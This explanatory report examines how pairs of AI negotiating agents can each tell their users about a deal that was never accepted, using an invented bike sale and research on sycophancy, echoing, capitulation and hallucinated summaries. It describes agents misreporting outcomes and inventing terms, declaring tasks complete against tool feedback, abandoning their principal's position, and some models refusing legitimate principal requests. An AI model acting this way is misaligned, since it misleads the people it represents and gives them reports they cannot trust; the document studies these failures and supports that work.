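# When two AI agents each report an agreement that was never reached

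## What does it mean for two AI agents to report an agreement that was never reached?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software gives it a goal, passes it incoming messages and lets it send replies or use tools, often without a person reading each step. People can have an agent handle a small negotiation, such as one over the price of a used bicycle, the date of a delivery or the terms of a job. If the other side also sends an agent, the two programs negotiate while the people they represent wait to hear the result.

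Sometimes two AI agents end a conversation warmly and each tells its own user that the agents reached a deal, even though neither accepted a definite offer from the other. This failure can be called *false consensus*.

Two principals, who may be people or organisations, negotiate through one agent each. Each agent's counterpart is the other side's agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a study of how loyal agents stay to their principals, divides the roles in much the same way. The principal delegates a task and gives the agent private facts, limits and instructions. The other side talks to the agent in a separate channel and never sees this private material. The private instructions are called the brief. The negotiation produces three texts: a transcript of the messages the agents exchanged, and a private report from each agent to its own principal. In the simplest arrangement, a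 principal reads only its own agent's report.

### An invented example: the cargo bike

In this invented example, Ana wants to buy Ben's cargo bike, and both leave the haggling to their agents. Ana's agent offers €900 for the bike with its spare battery. Ben's agent answers, "Great, we're close! I'd need to check the battery price." Ana's agent writes back, "Perfect, all set for the weekend", and Ben's agent replies, "Wonderful, see you then." The transcript ends there. Ana's agent tells her that she is getting the bike and the battery for €900 and can collect them on Saturday. Ben's agent tells him that he is getting €900 plus €150 for the battery, and that the buyer is coming on Sunday.

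In the first of the four messages, Ana's agent makes an offer that states the price and the goods but not the day. The reply from Ben's agent is the only message that responds to the substance of the offer, and it stops short of accepting. "Close" means that something is still missing, namely the price of the battery. The reply doesn't even fix €900 for the bike alone, since Ana's agent had offered €900 for the bike and battery together. Ana's agent then adds a rough time without addressing the battery. When Ben's agent answers "Wonderful, see you then", it agrees at most to a meeting at the weekend.

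| Term | What the transcript contains | Ana's report | Ben's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | An offer of €900 for bike and battery together, with no acceptance | €900 for both | €900 for the bike alone |
| Battery | Part of the offer; Ben's agent leaves its price open and neither agent returns to it | Included | €150 extra |
| Day | "The weekend" | Saturday | Sunday |

The last message is weak evidence that Ben's agent dropped its reservation and accepted the original offer, since it is a friendly sign-off that mentions neither the battery nor the money. Even if the agent did accept, Ben's report would still be wrong about the battery, and both reports would still name a day that appears nowhere in the transcript. The €150 figure doesn't appear there either. Two things went wrong, with different causes. Agreeable language led the agents to move past an open question, and afterwards they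 filled the gaps with invented terms.

### Three tests for a reported deal

False consensus occurs when both agents report a deal although the transcript contains no acceptance of one common set of terms. An acceptance is a clear assent to a definite offer. Anyone who has the transcript and both reports can check whether the transcript contains an acceptance, which terms it covered, and whether each report matches those terms.

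A keyword search is an unreliable way to tell whether two agents reached an agreement, as an audit in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) shows. The audit covered 30 free-text negotiations by a small model, llama-3.1-8b-instant. A parser looked for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own and for a division of goods in a fixed format, and by that measure 27 runs ended in agreement. The auditors read the other three in full. In two of them the agents had really agreed, but one agent had written of "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word, and another had put the word on the wrong line. In the third, an agent had added ACCEPT to its own counter-proposal. The auditors did not reread the 27 apparent successes, so they would have missed any false consensus that the parser had counted as an agreement.

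Applied to variations on the bike sale, the three questions separate four cases.

| Case | In the bike sale | Acceptance of one set of terms? | Do the reports match each other? | False consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptance at all | The four messages above | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptance of words the two sides read differently | Ben's agent accepts "€900 with the spare battery"; Ben owns two spares, and each side has a different one in mind | No, only of the same words | Possibly word for word | Yes |
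| A real deal, misreported by one agent | The agents settle on €900 with battery, Saturday; Ben's agent tells him Sunday | Yes | No | No |
| Matching reports of a deal that does not exist | The four messages above, but both agents report €900 with battery, Saturday | No | Yes | Yes |

When one agent misreports a real deal, correcting its report to match the agreed terms fixes the problem. When the transcript contains no acceptance, there are no agreed terms for the reports to match, so Ana and Ben would have to negotiate again.

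The strangest of these cases is when both agents report the same non-existent deal. Ana and Ben could compare the reports and find no discrepancy. If both turn up on Saturday content with €900, no harm is done. But if Ben changes his mind on Friday, Ana will search the transcript in vain for the point where his agent agreed.

The case of the two spare batteries is the hardest to classify. Judging by the words alone, Ben's agent accepted, and many people would call the result a deal with a misunderstanding in it. This report counts it as false consensus because the terms of a deal are the actual things the words refer to, such as a particular battery or day, and the two sides never settled on the same ones.

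### Grounding, and how a "yes" can hide a difference

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists who study conversation asked how much evidence speakers need before they treat something as understood. They call the work of getting that evidence grounding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) set out the theory in a form that others still use, building on a model from *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989). In one recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she answers, "have a car?" He has uttered a question, but he succeeds in asking it only when he has said "yeah" and she goes on to answer.

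In this model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One speaker presents an utterance, and the partner then gives evidence of having understood it. The two stop when they both believe that the partner has understood well enough "for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. They call the second phase "acceptance", but they mean only evidence of understanding, so a buyer who understands an offer and turns it down has still "accepted" it in their sense.

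The evidence can be slight. Clark and Brennan list acknowledgements such as "uh huh" and "yeah", a next turn that fits the one before, and continued attention. According to the theory, people get by on so little because they try to keep their joint effort as low as they can. By this standard, the bike conversation runs smoothly from start to finish. "Great" and "Perfect" are acknowledgements, and "see you then" fits well after "all set for the weekend". These replies are adequate evidence that the messages arrived, but almost no evidence that Ben's side will give up a battery for free.

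People want stronger evidence of understanding when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man who hates being stood up in public places and so wants strong evidence that his friend has understood the arrangement. Speakers have special techniques for names, addresses and sums of money, where the exact wording matters. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the number back over 70% of the time. In another of their examples, a caller gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, and he can correct the listener's mistake only because the listener repeats the number aloud as "Forty-one". In the bike conversation, nobody states a figure after the opening offer.

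In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) measured how often people wrongly believe they have understood each other. They used the MapTask corpus, 128 recorded dialogues in which one person guides another along a route. Each person has a map that the other cannot see, and the maps differ on purpose. For 13,077 references to landmarks, the researchers recorded separately what the speaker meant and what the listener took it to mean. Not counting cases where the maps merely gave one landmark two names, 1.8% of references were misunderstandings in which each person had a different landmark in mind but thought they understood each other. The rate was 12.0% for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other, and 0.2% for landmarks identical on both maps.

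One of their dialogues resembles the sale with two spare batteries. The guide's map shows two places called "vast meadow", and the follower's shows only the upper one. The guide means the lower meadow. The follower asks, "a vast meadow?", the guide confirms, and the follower takes this to mean the upper one. They come to mean the same meadow when the follower happens to describe where it lies and the guide goes along with that. The mismatch returns when the guide mentions the lower meadow again and the follower cannot place it.

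These rates are uncertain because GPT-5 did the labelling, and a human who checked three dialogues found at least one error in 5.6% of 504 references. That error rate is large compared with the overall figure of 1.8%. The gap between 12.0% and 0.2% is much harder to explain by labelling errors, and it is more useful because it shows that confirmations fail most often when each side privately sees something different and the same words fit both. Two agents with separate briefs are in a similar position.

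In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether language models can notice such a difference. They gave the same dialogues to small open models that take both text and images, and asked whether the two speakers had the same landmark in mind. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they tested most fully, correctly identified 67.7% of the references on which the speakers had not (or not yet) converged when it had only the text. Adding both maps raised its overall score but lowered that figure to 51.8%, and with the guide's map alone it was 43.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats what the speakers *could* share as already shared. The pattern was clearest in this model and varied across the other four. The single-map condition is the most relevant here because an agent that writes a report also holds one side's private information. However, the models were judging other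 people's conversations about maps rather than summing up their own negotiations, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

### Where misunderstanding stops being the explanation

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives a broader account, combining work from nine fields. It defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker sought to communicate, M, and the meaning the listener reconstructed, M̂. The divergence must reach a threshold, d(M, M̂) ≥ τ, which depends on whether the listener would act, commit or conclude differently. If Ana pictures a green bike and Ben's is blue, and neither cares, the difference is below the threshold, but a difference over the price of the battery reaches it. Detection has a separate threshold, so a misunderstanding can be complete without anyone noticing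 it.

The taxonomy lists eleven mechanisms. Eight of them create a divergence, two make an existing one worse, and the last, repair failure, governs whether it comes to light. Several fit the bike sale:

- *Illocutionary force mismatch*: the listener gets the words right and the act wrong. Ben's agent put the offer on hold, and Ana's agent carried on as if it had said yes.
- *Encoding ambiguity*: an expression allows two readings and the listener picks the wrong one. "The weekend" contains two days.
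- *Referential misalignment*: the same expression picks out different things for each side, as with the two spare batteries.
- *Repair failure*: neither agent asks about the battery again.

People normally recover from misunderstandings through repair. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people stopped to repair something about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian argues that an AI agent relaying messages between two others removes this safeguard, because no one in the chain can notice a divergence that entered earlier. The argument is plausible but untested. The taxonomy is conceptual, its evidence concerns people, and Abbaschian alone coded its nine illustrative cases, most of which were constructed or stylised.

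Misunderstanding also covers only part of false consensus, because it requires a meaning that someone tried to convey. Neither agent tried to convey €150 or Sunday, so Ben's agent cannot have misunderstood its counterpart on those points. Ana and Ben have not misunderstood anything either, since each understood the report exactly as written, and the report was wrong. Misunderstanding can fully explain the sale with two batteries, but terms that appear only in a report have to be explained by how agents write reports.

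### Bad deals, lies and the psychologists' "false consensus effect"

An agent can also fail its principal by striking a real deal that it should have refused. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a car buyer says "Take $11,500 or I walk" and the seller's agent replies "$11,500 works", although the seller's minimum was $12,000. The agent clearly accepted, so the agreement is real even though it is bad for the seller. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) pooled 13,755 agreements by agents running on 17 models and found that 48% were not faithful to the principal, for instance because the agent went past the principal's limit or closed without a required approval. The "false agreement rate" in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also measures real but unwise deals, in this case those made when no price could have suited both sides.

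Lying differs in another way, because a liar means to create a false belief. Abbaschian leaves deception out of the taxonomy for that reason. The three tests for false consensus compare texts, so they can be applied without deciding what an agent intended, or whether a language model intends anything. Ben gains nothing when his agent invents a figure of €150 that Ana has never heard of. If evidence showed that an agent had registered the lack of a deal and reported one to mislead, the reports would still fail the tests, but deception would be the better description.

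Psychologists use almost the same phrase for something else. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, showed that people overestimate how common their own choices are. In their first study, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories and guessed what their peers would do. One story asked whether they would let a supermarket use a film of them in an advertisement. Those who would sign the release guessed that 75.6% of their peers would sign too, while those who would refuse guessed 57.3%. This is a bias in one person's estimate of many other people, and it requires no conversation. Abbaschian does connect the two ideas, counting the effect among the reasons speakers assume that others share their background knowledge and so see no need to check.

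## How does agreeableness on both sides end a negotiation too early?

In the sale of the cargo bike, the price of the battery was still unsettled after the second message, and neither agent raised it again. This happens only if one agent treats the other's friendly reply as an answer and the agent that sent the reply doesn't correct the mistake.

The habit probably begins in training. Developers usually finish a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people which of several replies they prefer and adjust the model towards those. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree more than the facts justify, a tendency known as sycophancy. A chatbot defers to the person it serves, but a negotiating agent talks to somebody else, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* argues that the same trained deference then makes it abandon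 its principal's position. The paper takes the link between training and deference from earlier research on chatbots, so that link is plausible but not proven for negotiating agents.

An agent shows *sycophantic accommodation* when it agrees with or adapts to its counterpart for the sake of agreement, not because the terms are acceptable.

### Four friendly messages, step by step

The bike sale shows how two accommodating agents can talk past an open question.

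1. An open point gets an approving answer. Ben's agent writes "Great, we're close!" before it mentions the price of the battery.
2. The counterpart reads the approval as acceptance. Ana's agent has a compliment and a reservation in front of it, and "Perfect, all set for the weekend" responds only to the compliment.
3. The other side lets this stand. Ben's agent could write "Not yet, the battery is extra", but that would contradict a counterpart who sounds pleased. It writes "Wonderful, see you then."
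4. Each confirmation becomes evidence for the next. Ben's agent writes its last message with "all set" already in the conversation, and nothing marks those words as a guess.
5. Nobody asks the clarifying question. "Does €900 include the battery?" would have brought the difference into the open. After two goodbyes, neither agent has an occasion to ask it.

Either agent could have broken this chain, but how much safer two agents are than one depends on how often they fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent overlooks an open point in 30% of negotiations. If the lapses were independent, both agents would overlook it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of negotiations. If they always lapsed together, both would overlook it in 30%. Similar training pushes the rate towards 30%, and so does step 4, because one agent's "all set" gives the other a reason not to ask.

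### Confirmations that feed on each other

Simulated housework provides the clearest record of steps 3 and 4. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave two agents, a robot and a humanoid, joint tasks in a simulated home, such as moving objects between rooms. Each agent kept a private map of what it had seen, and the two could exchange messages labelled by type, such as status report or confirmation. In several episodes, one agent reported that a phase of the task was complete and the other confirmed it. Both then stopped planning, and the episode ended with the task unfinished. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call this "premature termination via confirmation". In the same episodes, pairs that could not communicate kept working and finished the remaining steps.

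In one episode, the agents had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then to the dining room. According to the simulator, there was no kettle at any point in the episode. The robot's first message said that it had moved the kettle, while the humanoid reported at the same time that it could not find one. One step later, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle phase was complete. When the robot then admitted that it did not know where the kettle was, the humanoid told it that the phase was already done, and the robot accepted this. Much later, the humanoid reported that it had fetched the kettle from the entryway and was placing it on a dining-room chair.

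The robot's admission was true and came early enough to save the task, but it failed because the humanoid treated an earlier confirmation in the conversation as better evidence than its own failed search. The pair completed none of the task, whereas a silent pair had completed 83% of it. The agents still used all their allotted steps, so the false belief did not end this episode early. The trouble also began with a claim the robot had made up, not with agreement.

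Talking made the agents less successful overall. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, silent pairs succeeded in 70.6% of tasks and talking pairs in 52.9%. Yet the talking pairs looked far better coordinated, with both agents choosing the same action in only 1.5% of joint decisions, compared with 94.1% for silent pairs. When messages didn't use up any of their steps, the agents sent about three and a half times as many and succeeded in only 41.2% of tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also did worse with dialogue. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute most of the harm to references to objects that neither agent had seen, and they do not say how often premature confirmation occurred. All three models are old, and the agents shared a goal, so neither could gain from the other's mistake.

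In *PARLEY*, a study at Microsoft, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o, another old model, solve puzzles together. One puzzle required them to reproduce a target pattern on a three-by-three grid, where one agent could place only crosses and the other only circles. Both saw the same grid and could call a tool to check it. In one conversation, the tool reported one remaining difference, but the agents wrongly declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the discrepancy on "an error in the verification system".

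Hernandez and Wilson ran 400 conversations across four puzzles, and the agents succeeded in 60.5% of them. GPT-4o, this time as a judge, picked out 1,621 errors in the transcripts. Verification errors were the largest group, at 34.7%. They include failing to check progress and losing track of the current state, as well as declaring a task complete too soon, so the figure is not a rate of premature agreement.

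Verification errors appeared in 89.3% of the conversations that succeeded and 70.3% of those that failed. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs checked more and so had more chances to get a check wrong. In a statistical model that controlled for the puzzle and the other types of error, however, verification errors were associated with failure, and ignoring feedback from the tool or the partner was associated with it about twice as strongly.

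The rules of the puzzles also help explain why a false "perfectly match" did so little damage. A conversation ended only when the agents had solved the puzzle or used 30 turns, so agents that claimed too soon to have solved it lost a little time and had to carry on. In the bike sale, the agents had no outside check to show that they had more to settle.

### When an agent starts to talk like the other side

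An accommodating agent can go beyond agreeing with its partner and drop its assigned role to mirror the partner instead. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure, which it calls echoing. The Salesforce team paired 22 customer-agent set-ups with three seller agents, for 66 pairings, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. Most were about selling hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, and a medical consultation served as a comparison.

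In one of the hotel conversations, the hotel's agent offered a room with late checkout for $160 and asked whether the customer wanted to proceed. The customer's agent replied "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you", recited the terms and asked whether the *hotel* would like to finalise the booking. The hotel's agent took this approval and question as a yes and announced that the booking was confirmed. This closely resembles the second step in the bike sale, although here the customer's agent had at least repeated the room and the price.

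Echoing rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, depending on what the agents were trading, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for non-reasoning models. Letting them reason for longer made no difference. Two open Llama models echoed in only around 10% of conversations, which led Shekkizhar and colleagues to suspect that training data and later fine-tuning matter more than size, but their experiment did not vary the training. The briefs also encouraged some of the agents' warmth by telling both to be "conversational and friendly".

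To measure echoing, the researchers gave GPT-4o each complete conversation, a description of each agent's role and a list of warning signs, such as a customer's agent that says "We have availability". GPT-4o decided whether an agent had stepped out of its role and, if so, which agent and in which message it first happened. People who reviewed 150 conversations agreed with 91.1% of these verdicts. Other models found echoing more often. On the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o found it in 28.0% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%, so the measured rate depends a good deal on which model is the judge.

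None of this measures false agreement. The judge saw only the 93.2% of conversations that ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers told the human reviewers to disregard the outcome and any invented requirements. An agent can echo and still make a real deal. In one car sale, the dealer's agent quoted $35,500 and offered a backup camera for another $500. The customer's agent answered as if it worked for the dealership, saying it could include the camera "for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent replied "Perfect!" and started the paperwork. The exchange contained a definite offer followed by clear assent, and the buyer saved $1,000.

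The study also gives no sign that echoing ends negotiations early. Echoing began on average between the seventh and eighth turns, and conversations with echoing ran slightly longer than those without it, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7. A longer conversation gives an agent more chances to start echoing, so the difference does not prove that echoing prolongs negotiations. When agents had to state their role in every message, a simple kind of structured response, the rate of echoing fell to 9%. But the researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on Gemini, which had produced the highest rates.

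The study does establish that many agents lose track of whose side they are on while the transaction proceeds as normal. An agent in that state is less able to press for an answer to its own principal's question about a battery.

### Giving up a position

Quiz questions make it easier to see when an agent gives in without good reason, because they have a right answer. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, had groups of two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, debate multiple-choice questions over five rounds. They recorded how often an agent abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement, and used GPT-5-mini to score from 0 to 100 how much each agent merely echoed the others. On a set of common-sense questions, the two measures were strongly correlated (0.902).

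That correlation is inflated because the two measures partly count the same behaviour. GPT-5-mini's scoring instructions were to look for answers that an agent had changed to match the others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a correct answer in a debate has often done this.

Another part of the study bears more directly on agreeableness on both sides, because it varied how agreeable each debater was. Prompts set each agent at one of eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that argues its own view to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. When two Qwen agents debated the common-sense questions, they did worst when both were peacemakers. The gap was small, though, with 81.98% correct for that pair and 83.87% for the best combination, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. In debates between Qwen and Llama, accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, and two troublemakers did best.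 The largest gap in the study was 5.9 points, on a harder set of questions.

So mutual agreeableness did little harm. One likely reason is that debaters who choose the same answer at the start have nothing to concede. Negotiators usually begin with different aims, so agreeableness could do more harm there, but we can't measure how much more with a quiz. Yao and colleagues also report a "disagreement collapse" rate of up to 86.36%, for pairs of Llama agents. That rate covers every debate that began with at least one correct answer and failed to end in correct agreement, including those in which the agents were still arguing, so it is not the rate at which agents caved in.

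Unlike a debate partner, a buyer gains when the other agent gives way. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* calls it capitulation when an agent concedes its principal's position under pressure, such as an ultimatum or false urgency. In a longer version of its used-car example, the seller's agent says "$11,500 works" and then "Let me check with the seller", giving the approval before the condition, as Ben's agent did. A buyer who notices only the approval will think the car is sold, while the seller may still expect to be asked.

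Of the 13 models tested in the paper, nine harmed the principal in about 20% of cases or fewer. This score covers several kinds of failure, not only capitulation. Three other models failed in more than half of the cases, mostly because they refused legitimate requests from their own principal, so not all models are too agreeable. (The lead author works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents for phone disputes, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.) A false consensus like the one in the bike sale needs two accommodating agents. An agent that refuses too readily would have annoyed Ana but would probably have stopped the sale over the battery.

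### Evidence that agents check what they accept

If accommodation were as strong as the mechanism requires, agents would accept a counterpart's wrong conclusions about as readily as its right ones. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, looked for this and found something more reassuring. In one game, two agents each receive a position from the same game of chess and must work out through conversation which came first. An agent sometimes proposes an answer before formally committing to it, and the other agent can accept or dispute the proposal. With a limit of eight turns, such proposals occurred in 42.9% of conversations between Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and 21.4% of those between Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, both with reasoning switched on.

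The agents accepted correct proposals far more often than incorrect ones. When Flash agents accepted a proposal, it was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 83.4% accuracy across all their games. For Pro agents, the figures were 95.0% and 91.4%. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the agents judged each other's proposals critically and that sycophantic acceptance did not noticeably reduce their success.

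This is good evidence that agents don't say yes to everything, but they did not reliably reject the wrong proposals. Pro accepted incorrect ones at about the rate of chance, and Flash accepted them more often than that. Overall accuracy stayed high largely because the agents made few wrong proposals. The chess players shared a goal, so each had every reason to propose the correct answer. A counterpart in a sale has its own interests, and its summary of the deal may favour its own side more often than a chess partner's guess favours the wrong board.

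Another game in the same study raises a different problem for this mechanism. One agent described a picture, and the other had to find it among several. The researchers split a fixed number of words across two to sixteen turns. Accuracy fell as the number of turns rose, even though extra turns gave the guesser more chances to ask questions. The agents stopped early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could have used sixteen, although it had been told that asking for clarification was better than guessing wrongly.

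The guesser in that game had a description that seemed good enough and did not check it further, and deference played no part. Ana's agent may likewise have overlooked the battery because it did not keep a list of unsettled terms. If deference was the cause, a blunter agent should ask about the battery, but if the cause was poor tracking, a blunter agent will forget it too. The small effect of the troublemaker prompts and the agents' trouble with feedback in the grid puzzles both suggest that poor tracking is a large part of the cause. Agreeableness then makes the lapse harder to catch, because the other agent welcomes a premature "all set" instead of questioning it.

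### Telling politeness from a concession

The chess players were often polite in ways that didn't help them. Some form of the word "apology" appeared in 19.6% of the eight-turn conversations between Gemini 2.5 Pro agents. In a conversation between two Flash agents, one player challenged the other's account of where the bishops were. The other answered "My apologies, I misspoke" and then repeated the same account. An automated rater found sycophantic behaviour in 16–20% of chess conversations, with no clear connection to success. Eisenstein and colleagues call this sycophancy stylistic. That slightly understates the problem, because the rater most often found an agent endorsing a false or unsupported premise, which can affect the substance of a conversation.

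Still, friendly filler words such as "okay" and "um" do little harm by themselves. In an earlier study, people playing a similar picture game used such words in 89% of their conversations and chose the right picture 86–91% of the time. They used the words to keep the conversation moving and still found out what they needed to know.

A concession changes what a side has agreed to give or accept. One way to find a concession is to delete the approving words from a message and see which terms remain. Hardly anyone would see a sale in what remains of the bike conversation: an offer of €900 for the bike and battery, a need to check the battery price, a mention of the weekend and a farewell.

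| Message | Friendly wording | What the speaker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| "My apologies, I misspoke", followed by the same claim (chess) | An apology | Nothing, because the claim stays the same |
| "Great, we're close! I'd need to check the battery price" (bike) | Approval | Nothing, because the price remains open |
| "Perfect, all set for the weekend" (bike) | Approval | Nothing, because the offer already included the battery |
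| "$11,500 works" (used car) | Hardly any | At least $500, if the seller honours it |

The only real concession in the table is also the least enthusiastic message. "All set" is the most misleading of the four because an agent that sends it is claiming that the other side has already conceded, rather than offering a courtesy or a concession of its own. If the other agent replies with a courtesy, it appears to confirm the claim.

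## Why would an agent tell its user about terms nobody accepted?

After the bike sale conversation ends with "Wonderful, see you then", each agent still has to tell its user what happened. To write that report, it has the transcript, which leaves the price of the battery and the day of collection open, and its own brief, which may well specify both.

Suppose Ana's brief was "I want the bike and the spare battery, €900 at most for everything. I can collect on Saturday." Ben's was "€900 for the bike. The spare battery is another €150. Pick-up on Sunday, I'm away on Saturday." These briefs would explain every detail that appears in the two reports but not in the transcript.

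Ana's agent takes the price of €900 for both items from its own opening offer. Ana asked for exactly that, so nothing prompts the agent to check it. The transcript mentions only "the weekend", so the agent fills in Saturday, when Ana is free. Ben's agent reads the same messages but interprets them using Ben's brief, in which €900 is the price for the bike alone. The messages left the question of the battery open, so the agent takes €150 from the brief, along with Sunday as the day. Neither agent mentions that Ben's agent never said yes.

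Two agents can therefore write precise but incompatible reports from the same vague transcript without either inventing anything at random. More detailed briefs would make the reports more precise but no more likely to match. Suppose the agents leave *n* terms open, and each fills them in with what its principal wants. If the principals want the same thing on each term with probability *q*, independently of the other terms, the reports match with probability *qⁿ*. With two open terms and even odds on each, the reports match one time in four. A match is less likely when a term is a price, because buyers and sellers seldom want the same price.

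This account has three steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | In the bike sale | Demonstrated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills a gap | "The weekend" becomes Saturday for Ana and Sunday for Ben | Researchers have shown that models add plausible details to summaries. That an agent takes them from its brief is an inference. |
| The agent drops a condition | "I'd need to check the battery price" disappears | Demonstrated in medical documents, inferred for negotiations |
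| The agent announces success | Both agents report a deal | Demonstrated in file reviews and programming. That training causes it is an inference. |

### Guesses that fit the conversation

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) describe the kind of guess that turns "the weekend" into Saturday in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*. They had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarise everyday dialogues, and two linguists marked whatever the dialogue contradicted or did not support. In one dialogue, Peyton has been asking for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. That may be right, but nobody in the dialogue says so, and people also call their partners "honey".

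Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, because the conversation contains only circumstantial evidence for the statement. It is a mild form of hallucination, in which a model states as fact something its evidence does not support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained some inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors in the two language models' summaries, compared with 1% for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. More than half of BART's errors were logical, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation. The newer models' errors were harder to spot because they fitted the conversation.

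Ferracane and colleagues point out that such guesses can be reasonable in casual conversation, since people leave out what they both already know. Peyton and Cameron, for example, do not need to tell each other how they are related. But the agents in the bike sale left out the price of the battery because they had not settled it. An agent that treats both kinds of omission alike will report an unsettled term as one that both sides understood.

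GPT-4 and Alpaca had only the dialogue to work from. A brief would give an agent much more material for guesses, all of it favouring one side. The map experiments by Li and colleagues offer some indirect support, since their main model was worse at detecting that two speakers had different landmarks in mind when it was given one speaker's map. But nobody in these studies gave two models the same negotiation with different briefs and compared what they wrote.

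Newer models still make errors of this kind. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had Llama-3.3-70B summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, with instructions to stay faithful to the dialogue. Human annotators found at least one hallucination error in 70.3% of the summaries, but this is a wide category that includes putting two turns in the wrong order. Two narrower kinds of error are closer to false consensus. The summary may change the meaning of a remark, for instance by turning a question into a statement, or it may attribute to a speaker something that nobody said. Most kinds of hallucination error occurred in about 15–30% of summaries. The invented remarks came mostly near the end of the summary, where a report on a negotiation would normally give the outcome.

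Ramnath and colleagues also found that 20.8% of the summaries presented as fact something a speaker had only said. Ana's agent does the same with its own words if it writes "all set for the weekend" to its counterpart and then tells Ana that the collection is arranged.

AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into written notes, can invent decisions. Of the 20 systems Ontario had approved for doctors, nine fabricated information or suggested treatments that doctor and patient had never discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) adds that 60% of the approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

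These figures count systems, so they don't give the share of notes with an error. The tests also used just two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Some of the wrong drugs may be misheard names, a problem that agents exchanging text would not have. It is harder to explain a treatment that nobody mentioned as a mishearing.

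Lilach Bullock, a consultant, compared 20 AI summaries of calls with the recordings and found errors that mattered in six. One summary contained a deadline that nobody had mentioned. Another turned "maybe next quarter" into a firm commitment with a date. Bullock describes this as a rough sample from one inbox, and 20 calls are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the error in Ana's report can occur in summaries of ordinary business calls.

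### How "I'd need to check" disappears

Doctors write "possible pneumonia" when they are unsure, and that one word can determine whether a patient gets another scan or goes straight to treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether language models keep such words. They gave 1,200 clinical documents to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, and asked for either a handover summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient.

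When the new text still mentioned a medical finding, it dropped the qualifying words and presented the finding as definite in 38–45% of cases. The models added doubt in only 1–2% of cases. Nearly all the errors made the text sound more certain, whereas simple carelessness would likely produce errors in both directions.

The percentages cover plain negatives such as "no pneumonia" as well as hedges. Negatives made up about a third of the phrases in the collection. The program that extracted the phrases got about 82% of them right in a human check. Even so, the negatives would not explain why the models moved so consistently towards certainty.

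When Du and colleagues told the models to preserve uncertain statements, the share of findings that became definite fell to 24–29% in the clinicians' summaries, but only to 34–40% in the patients' versions. An agent's report to its user is more like the patients' version, since both give a simple account to someone who cannot easily judge the evidence behind it.

The models dropped hedges even though they could usually recognise them. When the researchers showed Gemini a single phrase and asked how much certainty it expressed, the model chose the right one of five levels in 78.4% of cases. So Ben's agent might correctly answer "Is the battery price settled?" and yet leave out of its report that the price is still open. Du and colleagues suspect that models put brevity and fluency first when they write summaries, and that their training texts often left hedges out for simplicity, but the experiment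 did not test that explanation.

Informal hedges such as "I'd need to check" may be even more likely to be lost than formal ones such as the clinical "cannot exclude". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined Japanese medical videos on YouTube and found that summarising the transcripts mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers shortened the text.

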